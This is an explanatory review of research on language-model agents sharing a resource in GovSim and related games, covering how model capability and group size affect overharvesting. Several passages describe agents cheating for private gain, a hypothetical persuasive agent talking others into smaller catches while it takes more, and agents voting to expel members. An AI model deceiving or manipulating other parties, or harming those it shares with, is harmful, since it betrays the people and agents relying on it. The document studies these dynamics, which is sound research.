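# Whether cooperation among AI agents over a shared resource holds as agents become more capable or more numerous

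## Shared-resource games and the question of scale

A common-pool resource is a stock that many users draw on, where keeping people out is difficult and whatever one user takes is gone for the others. Fisheries, pastures and groundwater basins are the usual examples; *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) also counts the atmosphere and the World Wide Web. Economists and political scientists have long studied why some groups preserve such a stock while others ruin it, both in the field and in simplified laboratory games with volunteers. Since 2024, researchers have also run these games with AI agents. Each agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that receives a description of the situation and replies with a decision, which the simulation software carries out.

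*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online service that can handle a limited number of requests and is used by many AI assistants at once, each acting for a different person. An assistant that sends as many requests as it can does well for its own user, but if most assistants do so, the service slows down for everyone. The first experiments put only five agents together, and in them the stronger models preserved the resource more often than the weaker ones. Deployed assistants may be far more numerous and far stronger, so it matters whether that result still holds under both conditions.

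### The commons problem

In *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, a passage from his 1968 *Science* essay, the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds of its sale, a gain of nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the loss from overgrazing, so he bears only a fraction of −1. He therefore keeps adding animals, and since every herdsman reasons the same way, the pasture fails. In a later article for the online economics library Econlib, Hardin argued that even herdsmen who fully understand the long-run damage are generally powerless to prevent it unless someone can coerce them. One selfish user gains an advantage over the restrained ones, and some of them give up their restraint when they see that they are losing out.

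The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying communities that escape this fate. Ostrom and colleagues concluded that tragedies of the commons are "real, but not inevitable", because people have organised themselves to manage shared resources for thousands of years. They cite a comparison of grasslands in which about three-quarters of the Russian pasture and more than a third of the Chinese had degraded, but only a tenth of the Mongolian, where herders had kept their traditional group property and seasonal movements. The three countries differ in more than their property rules, so the comparison is only suggestive. Hardin's prediction assumes that every user is selfish, short-sighted and indifferent to norms. Ostrom and colleagues found a mixture: free-riders who never cooperate, people who cooperate only with some assurance that others will not exploit them, people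 who cooperate first and hope for a return, and perhaps a few real altruists. Norms of restraint can take hold and spread if there are not too many free-riders at the start. Where norms are too weak, somebody has to make rules, monitor whether people follow them and punish those who don't.

### How GovSim works

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced the Governance of the Commons Simulation (GovSim) in *Cooperate or Collapse*, and most later work with language models starts from it. In its best-known version, five agents fish the same lake. All five run on the same language model and receive the same instructions, which are worded to encourage neither greed nor restraint. A ton of fish earns $1,000, and each agent's goal is to earn as much as possible in the long run. The instructions mention "many months" but give no end date, so an agent does not know when it could empty the lake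 without consequence.

The lake starts full, at 100 tons. At the beginning of each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, and the software carries out all five choices at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the software hands out the fish one ton at a time, at random, until none are left. A moderator then announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in an open group chat. They can propose limits, complain or make promises, but the promises aren't binding. Each agent notes what it wants to remember from the conversation. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock drops below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody can catch anything again. A run that avoids collapse ends after 12 months.

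GovSim has two other settings with the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds share 100 hectares of grass and each flock eats one hectare a month. In the other, factory owners share a river, and every pallet of goods they produce pollutes one percent of the water.

Suppose that each of the five agents takes 10 tons. They remove 50, the other 50 double, and the lake is back at 100. The group can repeat this for as long as it likes. Fifty tons is therefore the sustainability threshold of a full lake: the largest total harvest that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's. Piatti and colleagues write it as

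f(t) = max{ x : g(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t) },

where h(t) is the stock in month t, x the total harvest and g the growth multiplier. Since the stock doubles, the threshold is always half of what is in the lake, and it falls when the lake does.

Now suppose that the agents take 12 tons each and never adjust.

| Month | Stock at the start | Sustainability threshold | Total catch | Left before regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
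| 1 | 100 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0 |

If each agent takes two tons too many each month, the lake is empty in three months, when the agents ask for 60 tons and only 40 remain. The group could have prevented this after the first month, when the lake held 80 tons. A single month at six tons each would have left 50 tons and restored the full stock. The agents would have had to notice that ten tons each was no longer safe, and all of them would have had to accept a smaller catch at the same time.

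### What GovSim measures

Survival time is the number of months that the resource lasts, three in the example. Survival rate is the share of runs in which it lasts all twelve. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three settings, so a model's overall survival rate rests on fifteen runs, and one run more or less moves it by almost seven percentage points. (GPT-4o, the best model they tested, reached 53.3 percent, which is eight runs out of fifteen.)

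A group can keep its lake alive and still make poor use of it, and for this there is a measure of efficiency. It compares the total catch with what the group would have caught by taking the full lake's threshold every month:

u = 1 − max(0, T·f(0) − total catch) / (T·f(0)).

With T = 12 months and f(0) = 50 tons, the benchmark is 600 tons. The agents who took 12 tons each a month caught 160 tons before the collapse, an efficiency of about 27 percent. Five very cautious agents who took 5 tons each a month would last the whole year and catch 300 tons, an efficiency of 50 percent. GovSim also measures equality, using the differences between the agents' total catches.

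Over-usage, the percentage of individual harvests that exceed the sustainability threshold, is hard to interpret on its own because the threshold is ambiguous. The formula compares one agent's catch with f(t), which is defined as the limit for the whole group, 50 tons at a full lake. In some of the prompts, however, Piatti and colleagues use the same symbol for a single agent's share, which would be 10 tons. An agent that takes 20 tons is within the group limit but well over its own share. Comparing over-usage between two versions of GovSim is still informative.

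### Two other games

Much of the evidence on larger groups and stronger models comes from public goods games rather than games about harvesting a shared resource such as a lake. In a public goods game, each player has some money and chooses whether to keep it or pay it into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including those who paid nothing. With four players, one unit each and a pot that doubles, everyone ends with 2 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But a player who keeps its unit while the other three contribute ends with 2.5. In a single round, a player therefore earns more by keeping its money, whatever the others do.

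In a collective-risk game, a group must reach a target to avert a disaster. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original experiment, in which six people started with €40 each and had ten rounds to contribute a total of €120. They kept whatever they had not paid in if they reached the target, and otherwise lost it with a probability that the researchers set at 10, 50 or 90 percent. Even at 90 percent, only about half of the groups succeeded. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that many groups fell just short, so they paid most of the cost of prevention without getting the benefit.

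The incentives differ between these games. A selfish player in the collective-risk game has a good reason to contribute when its money will help the group reach its target, and no reason when the others will reach it anyway or have no chance. Its expectations of the others can therefore decide whether it contributes. In the simple public goods game, those expectations don't change the best selfish choice in a single round. With a shared stock, an agent that overfishes reduces its own future catches along with everyone else's, and an agent that had the lake to itself would hold back out of pure self-interest. Piatti and colleagues class GovSim as a type of repeated public goods game, which is fair as a loose grouping, but a model's behaviour in a one-round contribution game is weak evidence of how it would treat a lake.

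### More capable, more numerous

A more capable agent can be one that predicts the resource better. For example, it can work out that a lake holding 80 tons of fish supports a catch of 40, and that last month's agreement is out of date. Piatti and colleagues suspected that most of their models failed because they lacked this kind of foresight. Foresight should usually help the group, but an agent that correctly predicts that the others will empty the lake next month has a strong reason to take what it can now.

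An agent can also become better at pursuing its own payoff. Suppose four agents keep to 10 tons each and the fifth takes 14. The lake then regrows to only 92 tons, and the group has to cut the next month's catch from 50 tons to 42 to refill it. If all five share that cut equally, the fifth agent gives back only 1.6 of the 4 tons it gained. A model that follows this calculation may well overfish more than one that copies the others. Whether it does depends on how it predicts the others will respond and whether it gives weight to anything besides its own catch.

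A persuasive agent might talk a careless group down to 10 tons each, but it might just as easily convince the other four to take 9 tons each while it takes 14, for a total of exactly 50. In the second case, GovSim would record a full lake, perfect survival and perfect efficiency, and only the equality score would reflect the uneven split.

If researchers add agents without enlarging the lake, each agent's sustainable share shrinks. In GovSim, fifty agents can sustainably take one ton each from a full lake every month. With a hundred agents, half must go without each month because GovSim only allows catches in whole tons. The group then has to agree on who goes without, which is harder than agreeing on a common limit.

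Willis and colleagues instead let the stock grow with the group, in a shared-resource game for 4 to 256 agents with a capacity of four units per agent. When the stock is full, a restrained agent takes 2 units and an intensive one takes 4, whatever the group size. Larger groups therefore face no extra scarcity, but each agent still has a smaller effect on the whole and is less likely to be noticed. The agents are anonymous and cannot talk, and each learns only how many others cooperated in the previous round, so group size alone cannot explain a difference between these results and GovSim's.

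Human groups find it harder to cooperate as they grow, even when there is enough for everyone. In the Econlib article, Hardin wrote that when a colony of Hutterites, a religious people who hold their goods in common, approaches 150 members, shame stops working and people begin to contribute less and ask for more. Ostrom and colleagues agreed that shared norms once depended on people being able to identify one another, but thought that the internet and tracking devices now let large groups watch each other's behaviour. They treated rapid growth as a separate problem from size, because newcomers who arrive quickly may not know the rules or how the resource works. Both observations may apply to software agents, which could be easy to monitor and could also multiply very fast.

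Finally, a larger group of agents can consist of copies of one model, as GovSim's five fishermen do. Fifty people fishing the lake would differ somewhat in temperament, and one person's misjudgement might cancel out another's. Copies with the same instructions are likely to make the same mistake in the same month, though they may also agree on a limit more easily. The mixture of free-riders and cooperators, which is central to Ostrom's account, would then depend largely on which model people use and what they tell it to do.

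Piatti and colleagues left larger and more varied populations to future work. They also expected better models to show more sophisticated behaviour, which could make agents better at managing the resource or at cheating. The question is which of these changes help agents preserve a shared resource, which harm it, and whether a gain such as better foresight can make up for each agent's smaller stake in a larger group.

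## Whether stronger models plan better and so preserve the resource

The finding that stronger models take better care of a shared resource comes from GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and colleagues. They report testing fifteen models, although their full tables list sixteen. The weakest included small models from Meta and Mistral that anyone can download and run, and the strongest came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Newer models have since replaced all sixteen, so the scores show how models performed in the first half of 2024.

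The table gives the number of runs, out of five in each setting, in which the resource lasted all twelve months. A number followed by B is a model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River | Survival rate | Average survival time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 | 46.7% | 6.9 |
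| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 | 40.0% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.7% | 3.9 |
| The other eleven | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

The five models that preserved the resource for a year in at least one run were among the largest and most capable of their time. But size alone was not enough. Llama-3-70B is almost nine times as large as Llama-3-8B, yet both ruined the resource in the first month of every run.

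Most of the eleven models at the bottom failed in that way. Their agents averaged 20 tons each for the whole year, a fifth of a full lake, because they emptied it at the first opportunity. The first catch comes before the first discussion, so the benchmark measured only one decision for these models, which each agent made alone. Their zeros therefore don't measure how well they would have negotiated or kept an agreement.

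The order of the top three models means little, since a single run separates GPT-4o from Claude-3 Opus, and Claude-3 Opus from GPT-4-turbo. Each model's fifteen runs are also not fully independent. Piatti and colleagues had the models pick their most probable next word at every step, which removes most of the randomness, so repeated runs in one setting tend to resemble each other. For example, GPT-4-turbo preserved the lake in all five lake runs and lost the pasture after exactly two months in all five pasture runs.

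That contrast is odd because the fishery and the pasture have the same arithmetic, so a model that had worked out how the stock regrows should have done about equally well in both. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because an agent has to track only the fish, while a shepherd has to relate sheep to grass. Claude-3 Opus doesn't fit this explanation, because it did better with the pasture than with the fishery. It also ruined the river in the first month of every run. Whatever understanding these models had of conserving a stock depended heavily on how the problem was described.

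### Four tests of planning

To find out what the failing models lacked, Piatti and colleagues gave every model four tests outside the game, each with 150 problems. The model received the rules and the current stock, and could not talk to other agents. For a lake with 80 tons of fish, the questions would be as follows.

- *Simulation dynamics.* If each of the five fishermen catches 10 tons, how many tons will there be next month? The answer is 60. For a stock of N and an individual catch of M, it is max(0, min(100, 2(N − 5M))).
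- *Sustainable action.* How many tons would you catch this month? Any amount from zero up to the sustainable limit counts as correct.
- *Sustainability threshold, with an assumption.* If everyone catches the same amount, what is the most that each can take and still leave at least 80 tons next month? The answer is 8.
- *Sustainability threshold, from beliefs.* This is the same question without the statement that everyone catches the same amount, so the model has to supply its own guess about the others.

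For each of four tests, they then fitted a straight line relating the models' average scores to their average survival times. R², the share of the variation in survival time that the line accounts for, was 0.69 for simulation dynamics, 0.92 for sustainable action, 0.76 for the threshold with the assumption and 0.82 for the threshold from beliefs. Piatti and colleagues concluded that most models fail because they cannot think through the long-term effects of their actions on the group.

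These close fits don't establish that better planning preserves the resource. The models also differed in size, age and training, and a model that is better at one intellectual task is usually better at most others, so scores on a chemistry exam might have predicted survival time too. Most of the models survived only about one month, so the fit largely reflects the gap between them and a few stronger models. To show that planning is the cause, researchers have to change how well a model plans without changing anything else about it.

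The sustainable-action question has the closest fit, 0.92, but is the least informative, because it is nearly the same as the first move of the game. The rules and the request are the same, and only the stock varies from problem to problem. A model that takes too much in the test will probably take too much in the first month, which is when the game ended for most of these models.

Two of the models could work out the sustainable limit when asked, but rarely did so unprompted before deciding how much to take. When the question was about fish, Llama-3-70B calculated the threshold correctly 100 percent of the time with the assumption and 76 percent without it. Yet when Piatti and colleagues simply asked how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount in only 4 percent of the problems, even though the fishing prompt tells the agent to think step by step. In the game, its agents emptied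 the lake at once. On the river problems, Claude-3 Opus got the threshold right at least 99 percent of the time on both versions of the question, but chose a sustainable level of production in 10 percent of the problems.

(A few of the low scores may be the fault of the questions. In the river version of the simulation-dynamics test, as printed, the model has to state how polluted the river will be, but the marking formula gives the share that is still clean. GPT-3.5 scored 91 percent on this test with the pasture and 6 percent with the river.)

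GPT-4o calculated the lake's threshold almost perfectly, and its agents survived every run, but each caught only about 6 tons a month when it could have caught 10. Their efficiency was 59 percent, compared with 91 percent for GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o's agents seem to have preserved the lake by fishing well below the limit, which takes caution more than foresight, and survival rates alone cannot distinguish the two.

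### Telling agents the limit

Piatti and colleagues also ran an experiment that changes what a model considers without changing the model. It uses universalization, which means judging an action by asking "What if everybody does that?" The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, and psychologists have found that people reason this way about shared resources. An agent that plans to take as many fish as it can would have to imagine all five agents doing the same, and would see that the fish population would collapse.

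The researchers added one sentence to each agent's memory, telling it that the fish population would shrink the following month if everyone caught more than a certain number of tons. The software calculated that number from the current stock, giving 10 tons each for a full lake and 8 for a lake of 80 tons. The sentence contained no appeal to fairness, and the payoffs stayed the same.

In cases where a model did not already last twelve months, groups given the added sentence survived four months longer on average, each agent caught 29 tons more over the run, and efficiency rose by 24 percentage points. The gain in survival time ranged from zero to eleven months, depending on the model and the setting. Claude-3 Opus was too expensive to include. The table shows survival time in months without and with the added sentence for six of the models.

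| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 10.4 | 1.0 → 2.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 12.0 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 12.0 | 3.2 → 12.0 | 3.6 → 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 6.6 → 12.0 | 9.2 → 12.0 |

This is much better evidence than the correlations because it compares each model with itself. Claude-3 Haiku could hardly ever calculate the lake's threshold, so the sentence gave it new information. Llama-3-70B could already calculate it well, so the sentence must have worked as a reminder when the model decided how much to catch. In the fishery, both models went from collapse in the first month to surviving every run. With the sentence, GPT-4o and Qwen-110B survived all fifteen of their runs, and GPT-4o's fishermen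 were no longer too cautious and caught nearly 10 tons a month.

It also suggests that the early collapses were mostly mistakes. Agents that emptied the lake in the first month ended the year with 20 tons each, while taking ten tons a month would have given each of them 120. Even an agent that cared only about its own income therefore had good reason to use the information. A selfish agent might still knowingly empty the lake if it expected the other four to do the same, but then a reminder about next month's fish stock should not have changed its mind so easily. It is harder to rule out that the models, which are trained to follow instructions, treated the number as a limit they were supposed to respect, without thinking about the lake at all.

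Knowing the limit does not always keep agents from exhausting a resource. Llama-3-70B could calculate the pasture's threshold, but even when its shepherds were given the number, the grass was gone after a month. The grass was shared less equally than before, with the equality score falling from 92 to 67, probably because some of the five copies held back while others kept overgrazing and took what was left.

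The added sentence contains both the idea of everyone acting alike and a figure for how much is too much. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tried to separate the two by testing prompts based on other kinds of moral and social reasoning, some with explicit numbers and some without. They confirmed that the original prompt helps, but traced the improvement mainly to the number. Prompts with numerical guidance consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. The four-month gain is therefore good evidence that many of the 2024 models would have preserved the resource if they had used the right figure, but weak evidence that moral reflection makes agents cooperate.

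If that is correct, the sentence should matter less to models that can find the figure themselves. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found a pattern of this kind when they varied how abstract the universalization prompt was and also tried a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's device of choosing rules without knowing one's own position. Older models benefited greatly from an explicit limit, whereas newer ones coped better when the limit was only implied.

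### Replications and newer models

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with eight of the original models, three runs each. The same models succeeded and failed as before. With GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, the fish stock lasted all twelve months in every run, and GPT-4o's agents again caught about 6 tons a month. The study also tested additional models, including DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model that anyone can download. Its agents also preserved the stock in every run, with an efficiency of 99.5 percent.

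They also added GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, and its results were a more extreme version of the original finding. Without the universalization sentence, each of the five agents caught exactly 20 tons in the first month, which emptied the lake. With it, each agent caught exactly 10 tons every month for the whole year. Because all five agents were copies of the same model, they made the same mistake at the same time, and the same sentence corrected all of them.

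The strong models' perfect record in this replication calls for some caution, partly because there were few runs. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o had already survived every fishery run in the original benchmark. They had failed in 16 of 20 runs as shepherds and factory owners, but Curvo and colleagues did not repeat those settings. When they translated the fishery prompts into Japanese, GPT-4o lasted eleven months instead of twelve, and DeepSeek-V3 preserved its fish stock but its efficiency dropped to 71.5 percent. Poor arithmetic can't be the only reason weak models fail, since most of them succeeded in a mathematically equivalent game about clearing rubbish from a shared house.

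The other two replications suggest that training in reasoning, as well as size, helps a model manage a commons. In 2024 the successful models were all large. Van Erven and colleagues reproduced that pattern and then tested reasoning models, which receive extra training in working through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. These did better than general-purpose models of similar size but needed more computing power. Silverio et al. found that a reasoning model with only 14 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, could sustain the resource. Its developers had made it by training a small Qwen model on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Two years earlier, a Qwen model five times as large had failed all fifteen of its runs.

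A large model is therefore no longer necessary to preserve the resource. It is less certain that reasoning training is the reason, because the newer models also differ from the old ones in their data and general training, and Silverio et al. point to model design and instruction tuning. Van Erven and colleagues compared models of similar size, which controls for size but not for these other differences. Still, the explanation fits the failure of Llama-3-70B. That model could do the arithmetic but did not use it when it mattered, and reasoning training rewards a model for working through a problem before answering.

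The closest thing to a GovSim score for models from 2026 comes from a modified version of the game. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 122B. Five agents again share a lake that holds 100 units of fish, and the stock doubles each round. But each agent now needs 7 units per round to survive. An agent that catches less must draw on its savings, and it leaves the game permanently when they run out.

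In the basic version, the five agents needed 35 units a round in total and the full lake could supply 50, so any equal catch between 7 and 10 units each would have kept everyone alive indefinitely. The agents could talk to each other but could not make binding rules. In 29 of the 40 runs (72.5 percent), at least one agent was left at the twelfth round, and in 21 of those nobody had starved. The other 11 runs ended early, even though the problem was easy. These figures cannot be compared with the 2024 figures because each agent had to catch 7 units a round. Most of the eight models are also small, cheap members of their model families, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

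A harder version tested whether agents would prepare for a shortage. The lake's capacity shrank from 100 to 65 units, which cut the sustainable catch in later rounds to 32.5 units, slightly less than the five agents needed. There was just enough for everyone over the whole game if they saved in the early rounds. Only 8 of the 40 groups had anyone left at the end, and only 2 avoided starvation entirely. One careless round could be fatal, so agents may have looked ahead and still failed. Even so, the result shows that success with a constant lake is a poor guide to how the same models handle a shrinking one.

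Rehm also compared the same models with and without extended reasoning, which the other studies did not do. The comparison used the harshest version of the game, in which the lake shrinks until it can no longer feed five agents, and the agents could propose laws and vote on them. Without extended reasoning, one run in 40 reached the end with nobody starving. With it, eleven did. The models, the game and the starting conditions were the same, so the improvement is hard to attribute to anything but the additional reasoning. In all eleven runs, however, the agents had passed laws that removed members from the group, so they preserved the lake only for those who remained. The measure does not count a removed member as starved.

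### Mistakes and temptations

On this evidence, stronger models tend to preserve the resource better, at least partly because they plan better. They are less likely to empty the lake by failing to work out what would happen next. Such a collapse hurts all agents, whatever their disposition, so there is no obvious reason for this improvement to reverse as models get better.

Agents can prevent that kind of collapse without giving up anything they would rather have. Cooperation is harder when one fisherman gains by taking 14 tons while the other four keep to 10. An agent needs foresight to avoid emptying the lake, but with the same foresight it may also see that it would gain from this smaller excess.

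In the replication by Curvo and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo's agents each caught exactly 10 tons a month for a year, which kept the lake full and the catches perfectly equal, though an agent could have gained by catching more. Three explanations fit these results equally well. The agents may not have noticed the gain, in which case a model that reasons better might start to take it. They may have noticed it but expected the others to complain in the group chat, in which case their restraint could disappear in a large group where nobody can tell who took what. Or perhaps they preferred equal shares and would have kept to them even if it meant ending up with less.

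## How adding agents changes the incentive to overharvest

An agent that understands how a lake's fish population regrows may still gain by overfishing, and how much it gains depends on how many agents share the lake. An agent that holds back gives up a large catch now in return for a share of every later catch, and that share shrinks as more agents join.

### The temptation in GovSim's lake

Suppose N agents share GovSim's lake when it is full, at 100 tons, and all but one take their sustainable share of 50/N tons. The last agent can do the same, or it can take everything the others leave, which ends the game. The others take 50 − 50/N tons in total, leaving 50 + 50/N tons. In a group of five, the last agent chooses between 60 tons at once and 10 tons a month for as long as the game goes on. Piatti and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from the rules of their game.

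What the monthly catches are worth depends on the discount factor b, the weight that an agent gives to a ton next month compared with a ton now. An agent may discount the future because it is impatient, or because the game may not last another month. The monthly catches are worth 50/N × (1 + b + b² + …), which adds up to 50/(N(1 − b)). Restraint therefore pays if

50 / (N(1 − b)) ≥ 50 + 50/N, which simplifies to b ≥ N/(N + 1).

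The threshold is 0.83 for five agents and 0.98 for fifty. This means that in a group of N agents, one that doesn't discount the future should hold back if it expects the game to last longer than N + 1 months, which is six months for five agents and 51 months for fifty.

| Agents | Monthly share (tons) | Catch from emptying the lake (tons) | Twelve months of restraint (tons) | Discount factor needed |
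|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 60 | 120 | 0.83 |
| 11 | 4.5 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 52.5 | 30 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 1 | 51 | 12 | 0.98 |

(GovSim allows only whole tons, so the rows for 11 and 20 agents are approximate.)

In a group of five, a selfish agent that trusted the others and expected to fish for a year would fish sustainably, because that earns it twice as much as emptying the lake. In a group of twenty, the same agent would empty the lake. The published five-agent runs are therefore weak evidence of whether a model would resist the temptation to overharvest, since that temptation hardly exists with five agents.

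The calculation assumes that the agents don't know when the game will end, as in GovSim. An agent that knew the twelfth month was the last would do best to fish modestly for eleven months and then take everything. With five agents, its total catch would be 170 tons. But every other agent could make the same plan, which gives each of them a reason to take everything a month earlier.

An agent can also cheat without emptying the lake, like the fisherman who takes 14 tons while the other four keep to 10. For each extra ton it takes, the group must catch two tons less the next month. If all N agents share that cut equally, the cheater loses 2/N of its gain, so it keeps 60 percent in a group of five and 96 percent in a group of fifty. With three or more agents, the cheater therefore gains overall, however patient it is. Patience protects the lake only if the others respond in a way that makes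 the cheater lose more than its equal share of the cut.

The harshest response is for the others to empty the lake the following month. An agent facing this threat would lose its future catches however much it overharvested, so if it cheats, it does best to take the whole lake at once. The condition b ≥ N/(N + 1) therefore applies again. If the agents are less patient than this requires, no threat can keep the lake full.

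### A larger lake and smaller boats

Enlarging the lake along with the group doesn't change the threshold. If the lake holds 20 tons per agent, each can keep taking 10 tons a month regardless of the group's size, but an agent that overharvests can also take more. In a group of fifty, one agent could take 510 tons at once instead of 10 a month, which is again 51 months' worth. A larger lake increases the one-time harvest and the monthly harvest by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

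A limit on individual harvests does change the threshold. Suppose each agent has a boat that holds 20 tons, twice its sustainable share. In a group of fifty, a cheat with a full boat reduces next month's stock from 1,000 tons to 980. It cannot end the game alone, so the others have time to respond. If they respond by filling their own boats, the lake is empty after the second month, and the cheat has had two good months instead of a long series of ordinary ones. Restraint pays if

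10 / (1 − b) ≥ 20 + 20b(N − 1)/N.

With the cap, this requires a discount factor of about 0.68 with five agents and 0.70 with fifty, and never more than 0.71, so agents in a large group need to be only slightly more patient than agents in a small one.

The cap works only if the other agents respond. If they simply repair the damage, an agent that cheats in a group of fifty still keeps 96 percent of its extra 10 tons.

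### The fish war

Economists have worked out what selfish planners do when nobody punishes overfishing. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models a conflict over fishing rights between two players who each take the other's actions into account. Each player's catch depends on the current stock and not on what the other did before, so neither can punish the other. *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) gives the solution for N countries.

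Each country values the logarithm of its catch, which means that every additional ton is worth less to it than the one before. The stock is a fraction of its natural maximum. If the countries leave an amount y in the sea, next year's stock is y^a, where the growth exponent a lies between 0 and 1. Each country also has a discount factor b. It looks for the fraction w of the stock that is best for it to take, given that the other countries choose theirs in the same way. In equilibrium, where no country can gain by changing its own fraction, w satisfies

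ab(1 − (N − 1)w) = 1 − Nw.

The right-hand side is the share of the stock that the countries leave in the sea. The bracket on the left explains why they don't leave more. If one country spares some additional fish, the others will take (N − 1)w of the resulting increase in next year's stock. Only the rest is of any use to the country that held back. Solving for w gives the share left in the sea:

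ab / (N(1 − ab) + ab).

With ab = 0.9, a single owner would leave 90 percent of the stock unharvested. Two countries would leave 82 percent, five would leave 64 percent and fifty would leave 15 percent. If the fifty countries acted as one, they would also leave 90 percent and divide the catch. Acting separately, each country expects the other 49 to take 83 percent of any increase in the stock that comes from its own restraint, so it has little incentive to harvest less.

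Each country predicts the stock and its rivals' catches perfectly, and each would be worse off if it alone fished less, so none of them is making a mistake. The collapses that better planning prevented in GovSim did come from mistakes, because the agents there would have earned more for themselves by fishing less. Once agents plan well enough to avoid those mistakes, the fish war gives no reason to expect that still better planning will help.

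The result doesn't depend on the logarithm. Antoniadou, Koulovatianos and Mirman proved in *Strategic Exploitation of a Common-Property Resource under Uncertainty* (2007) that an additional player always raises the total exploitation rate in such games if there is exactly one equilibrium in which all players take the same fixed fraction of the stock. Some of these games have partly random regrowth. The exploitation rate rises because, if the total catch stayed the same when a player joined, each player would get less and so value an additional fish more. They all therefore fish a little harder until the stock is low enough to stop them.

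Adding players may reduce the total catch as well as each player's catch. In a model of fish that spread through a habitat, *Spatial ecology, optimal control and game theoretical fishing problems* (2022) finds an equilibrium in which the total harvest approaches zero as the number of players grows. It also models the limits on each player's fishing capacity that governments typically impose to prevent overfishing.

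The fish war doesn't predict what would happen in GovSim, because the fish regrow differently. A small stock in the fish war regrows so quickly that the fish never die out, whereas GovSim's stock can at most double. If fifty GovSim agents left 15 percent of the fish each month, the stock would drop from 100 tons to 15, regrow to 30, and fall below the 5-ton limit in the second month. Agents that foresaw this would have a reason to fish differently, though not necessarily less.

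The fish war model also assumes that countries don't punish one another. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, let the countries take past behaviour into account and gave conditions under which the outcome is efficient. More generally, according to the literature reviewed in *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions*, sufficiently patient users can sustain cooperation if they can credibly threaten to punish anyone who stops cooperating. In theory, then, a large group of selfish agents can either preserve a resource or ruin it, depending on how they react to one another.

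### Hundreds of agents

Willis and colleagues tested how language-model agents react to one another in groups of up to 256. A model describes a strategy once, in plain language, and a short program carries it out, because asking a model for a decision every round would be slow and expensive with so many agents. In each round, the program reads the history of the game and returns either "cooperate" or "defect". People can inspect the program before using it, but the agents cannot talk to one another or change strategy during the game.

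The paper's May 2026 revision uses Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all recent models from the cheaper end of their makers' ranges. Prompts asked each model to write collective strategies, described as altruistic, benevolent, collective or prosocial, and selfish strategies, described as individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested or selfish. The models had to interpret these words themselves.

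In the public goods game, a typical collective strategy from Claude cooperates in the first round and continues as long as at least half of the other players cooperate. If fewer do, it still cooperates some of the time. A typical selfish strategy from GPT defects in the first and last rounds. In between, it cooperates only after at least half of the others have done so for two rounds in a row. If every agent used this strategy, none would ever cooperate, because each would wait for the others to start.

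Willis and colleagues tested groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents, varying how many had selfish instructions and how many had collective ones. All the agents in a group came from the same model. They played three games of 20 rounds each. The first two were the shared-resource game in which the stock grows with the group and a public goods game that doubles contributions. The third was a collective-risk game in which everyone receives 2 units if at least half of the group contributes, and an agent that doesn't contribute keeps 1 unit either way.

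In the shared-resource game, groups of Claude or GPT agents stayed efficient at every size when all the agents had collective instructions. With Gemini agents, efficiency fell to 50 percent in groups of 64. A large population can therefore preserve a shared resource without communicating or knowing who took what, if everyone has asked for an agent that serves the group.

Selfish instructions did not always ruin the resource. Gemini's selfish strategies were much more likely than those of the other two models to cooperate in the first round. Small groups of them did well in the shared-resource game, where early heavy harvesting is hard to undo and nothing is left to regrow if every agent harvests intensively in the same round.

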